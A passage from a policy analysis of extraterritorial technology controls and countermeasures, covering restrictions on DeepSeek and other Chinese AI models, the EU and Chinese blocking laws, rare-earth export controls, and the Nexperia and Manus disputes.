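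South Korea's privacy regulator did better than the Garante. It got DeepSeek to fix its practices, and the service resumed within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. They also think regulation has kept DeepSeek's share of Western markets low, though Western users also had strong American alternatives. DeepSeek's downloads rose 960 per cent worldwide in the nine months after R1's release, and it had 89 per cent of the market in China and 43 per cent in Russia.

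### American limits on Chinese models

The United States has mostly restricted its own officials. The Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department and Congress have limited the use of DeepSeek, as have several states, beginning with Texas in January 2025. Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and several European countries have also banned DeepSeek from government devices. These bans protect government data, but DeepSeek has lost little revenue from them because few officials were paying customers.

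A wider ban came up for debate in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, cites an Axios report that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. There was still no general ban by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

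U.S. law allows the government to go further. The Commerce Department can forbid transactions in technology from countries it calls foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power to bar Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling in the United States. Kaspersky closed its American business and continued to operate elsewhere.

A downloaded model is harder to remove than an antivirus subscription. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee investigated the use of Chinese models by companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In a joint report, they warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compared the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.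 The House Homeland Security Committee wants the government to find out which models are in use and to build an American alternative at a competitive price. A ban on downloaded copies would also face the legal objections to controlling published weights described earlier.

### Would losing customers slow a developer down?

A ban on Chinese models would take little income from developers whose American users run downloaded weights, because most of those users pay nothing. It would take more from developers whose customers pay for each query. If 30 per cent of Z.AI's revenue had come from the United States and Europe (an invented share), losing it would have cost the company about $43 million in the first half of 2026. That sum is a seventh of Z.AI's research spending in that period and about 1 per cent of the money it raised in July. According to the House report, state investment funds, state-owned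 shareholders and subsidised computing also help leading Chinese developers to bear heavy losses.

The loss would be smaller still for a developer that is short of chips, as Z.AI was when it paused sales of its programming subscription. If its American customers had left, it could have used the freed computing power to serve Chinese customers or train its next model.

A ban would do more damage over time. Investors in companies such as Z.AI pay for future growth as well as present sales. If the United States, Europe and Japan all closed their markets, investors would probably value Chinese developers less and give them less money for training. Developers would also lose data from foreign users, though according to the House report, American firms are already helping to supply data to train Chinese models. But China's home market is large, and DeepSeek's growth outside the West suggests that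 much of the rest of the world would stay open.

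## Blocking laws, retaliation and China's use of the same tools

A government that objects to another country's extraterritorial rule can forbid its own companies to obey it or retaliate by withholding something the other country needs. In 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told their companies to ignore an American embargo.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for it. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences,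 even for contracts they had already signed.

Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted their companies to deliver the equipment despite the US embargo. The British government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid the turbine maker John Brown and three other firms from complying with the embargo. France ordered Dresser France, whose parent company was in Dallas, to ship its compressors. After the equipment shipped, the US Commerce Department barred the companies responsible from buying American oil and gas equipment.

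A Dutch court examined the American claim to jurisdiction. A French company had ordered 2,400 sets of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company. Sensor refused to deliver because the goods were going to the Soviet Union. On 17 September the court in The Hague ordered it to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders a day. The court held that the United States could not base jurisdiction on nationality, because Sensor existed under Dutch law and was therefore a Dutch company. It also held that the United States could not rely on security or effects, because the sale had no direct effect within American territory.

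Reagan lifted the embargo on 13 November, after the allies agreed to study their trade policy towards the Soviet Union. The dispute was costing American suppliers sales and dividing NATO over a pipeline that would go ahead anyway. The European companies had formal orders from their own governments, and the American penalty cut off some of their supplies but did not shut them out of the American market.

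### The EU blocking statute and Iran

The European Union made this kind of resistance permanent law in November 1996, after Congress passed sanctions on foreign companies that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya. Its blocking statute forbids EU companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce American judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious harm by not complying with these laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

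The statute and a complaint the EU had brought at the World Trade Organization gave it something to bargain with. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived sanctions against the French oil company Total over an Iranian gas field, and the EU let its complaint lapse.

The waiver did not protect Total twenty years later. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, and the EU added the revived American sanctions to its blocking statute on 7 August, the day the first of them took effect. Total left its new Iranian gas project that month. In May it had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, that Americans held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project.

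A blocking law adds a cost to obeying the foreign rule. In the terms of the earlier condition, a company now complies with that rule when

*p × F + L > G + q × B*

where *q* is the chance that its own government punishes it for complying and *B* is what the punishment would cost. In Germany the maximum fine for breaking the statute is €500,000. For a company like Total, *L* ran into billions, so even a certain fine would not have kept it in Iran.

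In practice the fine was uncertain, because a company can say that it left a market for commercial reasons. Deutsche Telekom, which made about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian state bank's Hamburg branch in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it was not. National courts must also weigh the harm the company would suffer if it had to keep the customer.

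France, Germany and Britain also set up a company in 2019 to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

### China's framework and Decree 835

China began building its own defences in 2020 with an unreliable entity list, which the government uses to bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the first names were added in February 2023. In January 2021 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued blocking rules similar to the EU's. They cover foreign measures, such as secondary sanctions, that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government freeze the property of people and organisations behind foreign sanctions, refuse them visas and forbid dealings with them.

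Beijing used these powers sparingly at first. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* counts three additions to the unreliable entity list in 2024 and 67 in 2025, and notes that enforcement has mainly targeted American defence companies, which sell little in China.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree No. 835, which covers improper extraterritorial measures of every kind. The process has four main steps:

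1. The Ministry of Justice and other ministries examine a foreign measure. They consider whether it breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and how much it harms China. A company can ask them to start an examination.
2. If they find the measure improper, the ministry may publish an announcement. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so, though a company can apply for consent to comply.
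3. The ministry can order a company that complies anyway to stop. If the company disobeys this prohibition order, officials can fine it, restrict its trade and data transfers, and keep its staff from entering or leaving China.
4. A Chinese company that has suffered losses can sue whoever carried out the foreign measure.

The decree also creates a malicious entity list for foreigners who promote a foreign measure or take part in carrying it out. The government can freeze their property in China, bar them from trade and investment, and extend these penalties to organisations they control.

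Lawyers disagree about whom a prohibition order binds. The law firm Jones Day interprets it as binding everyone in China, while Reed Smith, another firm, describes an order addressed to a particular person or organisation. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, agrees with Reed Smith and adds that a company that ignores only the general announcement risks a lawsuit but no official penalty. The two lawyers also expect the malicious entity list to contain mostly politicians, think tanks and scholars, although nothing in the decree exempts businesses.

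Beijing first used the decree against the EU. On 15 May 2026 the Ministry of Justice declared an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to be improper, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Anyone in China now has a legal reason to refuse the Commission's requests for documents.

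The Chinese government does not appear to have used either the decree or the 2021 rules against American chip controls. If it used either against the November 2026 rule on data centres, and an operator in Johor then turned Moonshot away, Moonshot could try to sue the operator in China for its losses. Jones Day considers it unsettled whether Chinese courts would have jurisdiction over such a foreign defendant, and an operator with no property in China could ignore a judgment, much as Clearview has ignored its European fines.

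TSMC would have more to lose, since it has factories in Nanjing and Shanghai. But Chinese companies buy the chips those factories make, so Beijing would hurt its own industry by seizing or closing them.

### The first blocking order and the banks

MOFCOM issued the first order under its 2021 blocking rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after adopting them. The order protects five Chinese refiners that OFAC had sanctioned for buying Iranian oil, the largest of which was Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian. It forbids Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with the American sanctions on the five. It covers companies registered in China, so it also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign banks.

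Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* describes the result as a two-way conflict, because a bank in China risks Chinese penalties if it refuses to deal with the refiners and American penalties if it deals with them. The rules do not set the size of the Chinese fines. A bank can apply to MOFCOM for an exemption, and the ministry has 30 days to decide, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

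The biggest banks seem to have received gentler instructions in private. China's financial regulator advised them to suspend new loans to the five refiners and review their dealings with those companies, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* adds that the advice was verbal, that the banks were told not to call in existing loans, and that Reuters could not verify the report.

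investingLive (2026), a financial news site, dates the advice to before 1 May, so the banks were not defying an existing order. But Bloomberg reported that the pause was still in effect on 7 May, five days after the order. No public report shows whether the regulator later withdrew its advice or whether MOFCOM has punished any bank.

The compromise gave each government part of what it wanted. The refiners kept their existing credit, contrary to the American sanctions, while the largest banks avoided new business that could have led them to lose their dollar accounts. New credit matters to a company of Hengli's size. Its listed parent said in April that it expected to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit for the year, Fortune (2026) reported. A Chinese bank can also turn down a loan on ordinary credit grounds, a weakness the order shares with the EU statute.

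Washington was careful with the banks too. In August it sanctioned dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong over Iran's finances but left out the major Chinese banks, according to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*. That month The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* cited officials who ranked Hengli among the largest buyers of sanctioned oil. The blocking order may have helped Hengli keep buying, but smaller refiners had bought Iranian oil for years without that protection.

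If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI laboratory, MOFCOM could issue a similar order within days. The laboratory would probably keep its accounts but might struggle to get new loans from the biggest banks. That would be a modest loss for a company like Moonshot, which has raised most of its money by selling shares. The order would not make up for the larger losses described earlier, of foreign investors and overseas data centres.

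### Rare earths

China has had more effect on American rules by restricting what it sells. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Shipments slowed sharply, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week.

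Washington added its own pressure in late May by telling the main makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped that requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. Chinese chip designers regained this hard-to-replace software because American factories depended on China's rare earths.

On 9 October 2025 China went much further with MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made in other countries. Its main provisions closely resemble American rules:

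| Subject | American rule | China's notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign-made goods with domestic content | Covered above 25 per cent for most destinations | Covered from 0.1 per cent, for listed magnets, parts containing them and materials used to coat chips |
| Foreign-made goods that depend on domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
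| Domestic goods resold abroad | Covered wherever they are | Covered wherever they are |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered from 50 per cent ownership under the affiliates rule | Covered from 50 per cent ownership |
| Advanced chips and AI | Licences for AI chips and chipmaking machines | Case-by-case review for chips at 14 nanometres or below and for AI with potential military uses |

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $2,000 motor for a chipmaking machine, and its magnets contain $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium, one of the seven metals. The dysprosium is exactly 0.1 per cent of the motor's value, so the company would need a Chinese licence to sell the motor to a customer in the Netherlands. Under the American de minimis rule, the sale of a similar motor to China would come under the EAR only if the motor contained more than $500 of controlled American content.

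Each seller also had to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese rare-earth content. MOFCOM would still have found it hard to check sales between two foreign companies. But a manufacturer caught breaking the rules could have lost its supply of magnets, and few could have replaced them quickly. TSMC obeys BIS because it faces the same threat of losing supplies.

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) says the 50 per cent provision appears to respond directly to the BIS affiliates rule, issued ten days earlier. MOFCOM gave a different reason for the notice as a whole, saying that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users.

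### The truce and what remains in force

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to suspend both rules for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promise to suspend the October controls and the American promise to suspend the affiliates rule. The law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes the two suspensions as an exchange. The agreement also covered tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl.

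The part of the notice that covered foreign-made goods was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended it on 7 November. Nobody therefore knows how well China could have enforced it.

On 9 November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says they were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. If the talks fail, the affiliates rule and China's controls could return on the same day.

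Beijing has kept other controls, or has only paused them:

- The licence requirement of April 2025 for seven rare earths still applies, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter. The White House claimed that general licences for American buyers amounted to the "de facto removal" of these controls. Both can be true, since a general licence relaxes the requirement for some buyers and leaves it in place for others.
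- A ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons, is on hold until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)).
- Measures against 11 American companies on the unreliable entity list are suspended until January (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)).

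The truce has not stopped smaller acts of retaliation. After the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its military list, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities on 22 June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) said. The same day its finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies.

The truce seems to have protected companies inside China more than their suppliers elsewhere. Washington held back from listing DeepSeek, but BIS issued its data-centre rule ten days after the November extension and then listed Megaspeed and its affiliates in South-East Asia. Beijing can make Washington hesitate over a particular rule but has not been able to stop the main chip controls.

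### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also set off a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not cover Nexperia, a separate company, until the affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025.

The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under outside management. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it feared that Zhang was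 moving technology and production out of Europe.

Beijing responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. About 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe went to China for packaging. The chips are cheap, but cars cannot be built without them, so the ban soon threatened car production around the world, and Honda cut output in North America.

The deal between Trump and Xi also covered Nexperia. China agreed to let shipments resume, and Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* reports that MOFCOM began exempting exports for civilian use in November 2025. Suspending the affiliates rule freed Nexperia from the American restrictions. The Dutch government suspended its own order later that month, but the court case over control of the company continued.

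Since then courts in both countries have issued orders that the other side rejects. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

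On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). But Wingtech's most valuable asset is its stake in a Dutch company, so a Dutch court has something to seize. Wingtech's shares had fallen by more than 70 per cent in 2026 by mid-November (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)).

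The officials the court put in charge are now looking for investors to buy a stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but they deny planning this. European governments defied Washington over the pipeline in 1982, whereas in 2025 an American rule helped to start a dispute between the Dutch government and Beijing.

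### Manus

China has also reached an AI company that had left the country. Butterfly Effect was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. That summer the company turned Manus into a Singapore business and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move made it easier to raise American money, because US rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

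China's Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

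The authorities published no detailed reasoning. The security review covers foreign investment in China, so they had to treat the purchase of a Singapore company as the purchase of a Chinese business. They probably reasoned that Chinese engineers had developed the technology in China, and that neither moving it to Singapore nor changing the company's registration ended China's authority over it. American export law treats US-origin technology in much the same way.

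China had a stronger legal claim over the founders than over the company, because every state may regulate its own nationals. It also had more practical power over them. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. China can enforce such a ban without a foreign court or pressure through suppliers. Employees with family in China, or with plans to return, also had reason to cooperate.

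Meta could in theory have kept Manus, but it had a lot of Chinese business to protect. Its social networks are blocked in China, yet customers there, many of them exporters advertising to foreigners, brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Keeping Manus would also have left Meta with an AI company whose leading engineers could not travel or safely work for it.

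Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of it, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. By September it was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its future ownership was still unclear, though Tencent could reportedly become the largest shareholder.

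The order will probably make other Chinese founders doubt that moving to Singapore frees them to sell to an American company. It gives Beijing no similar hold over OpenAI or Anthropic, because most of their founders and engineers have no ties to China and neither company sells its models there. China would have to pressure them through their suppliers, such as the chipmakers that need Chinese metals.
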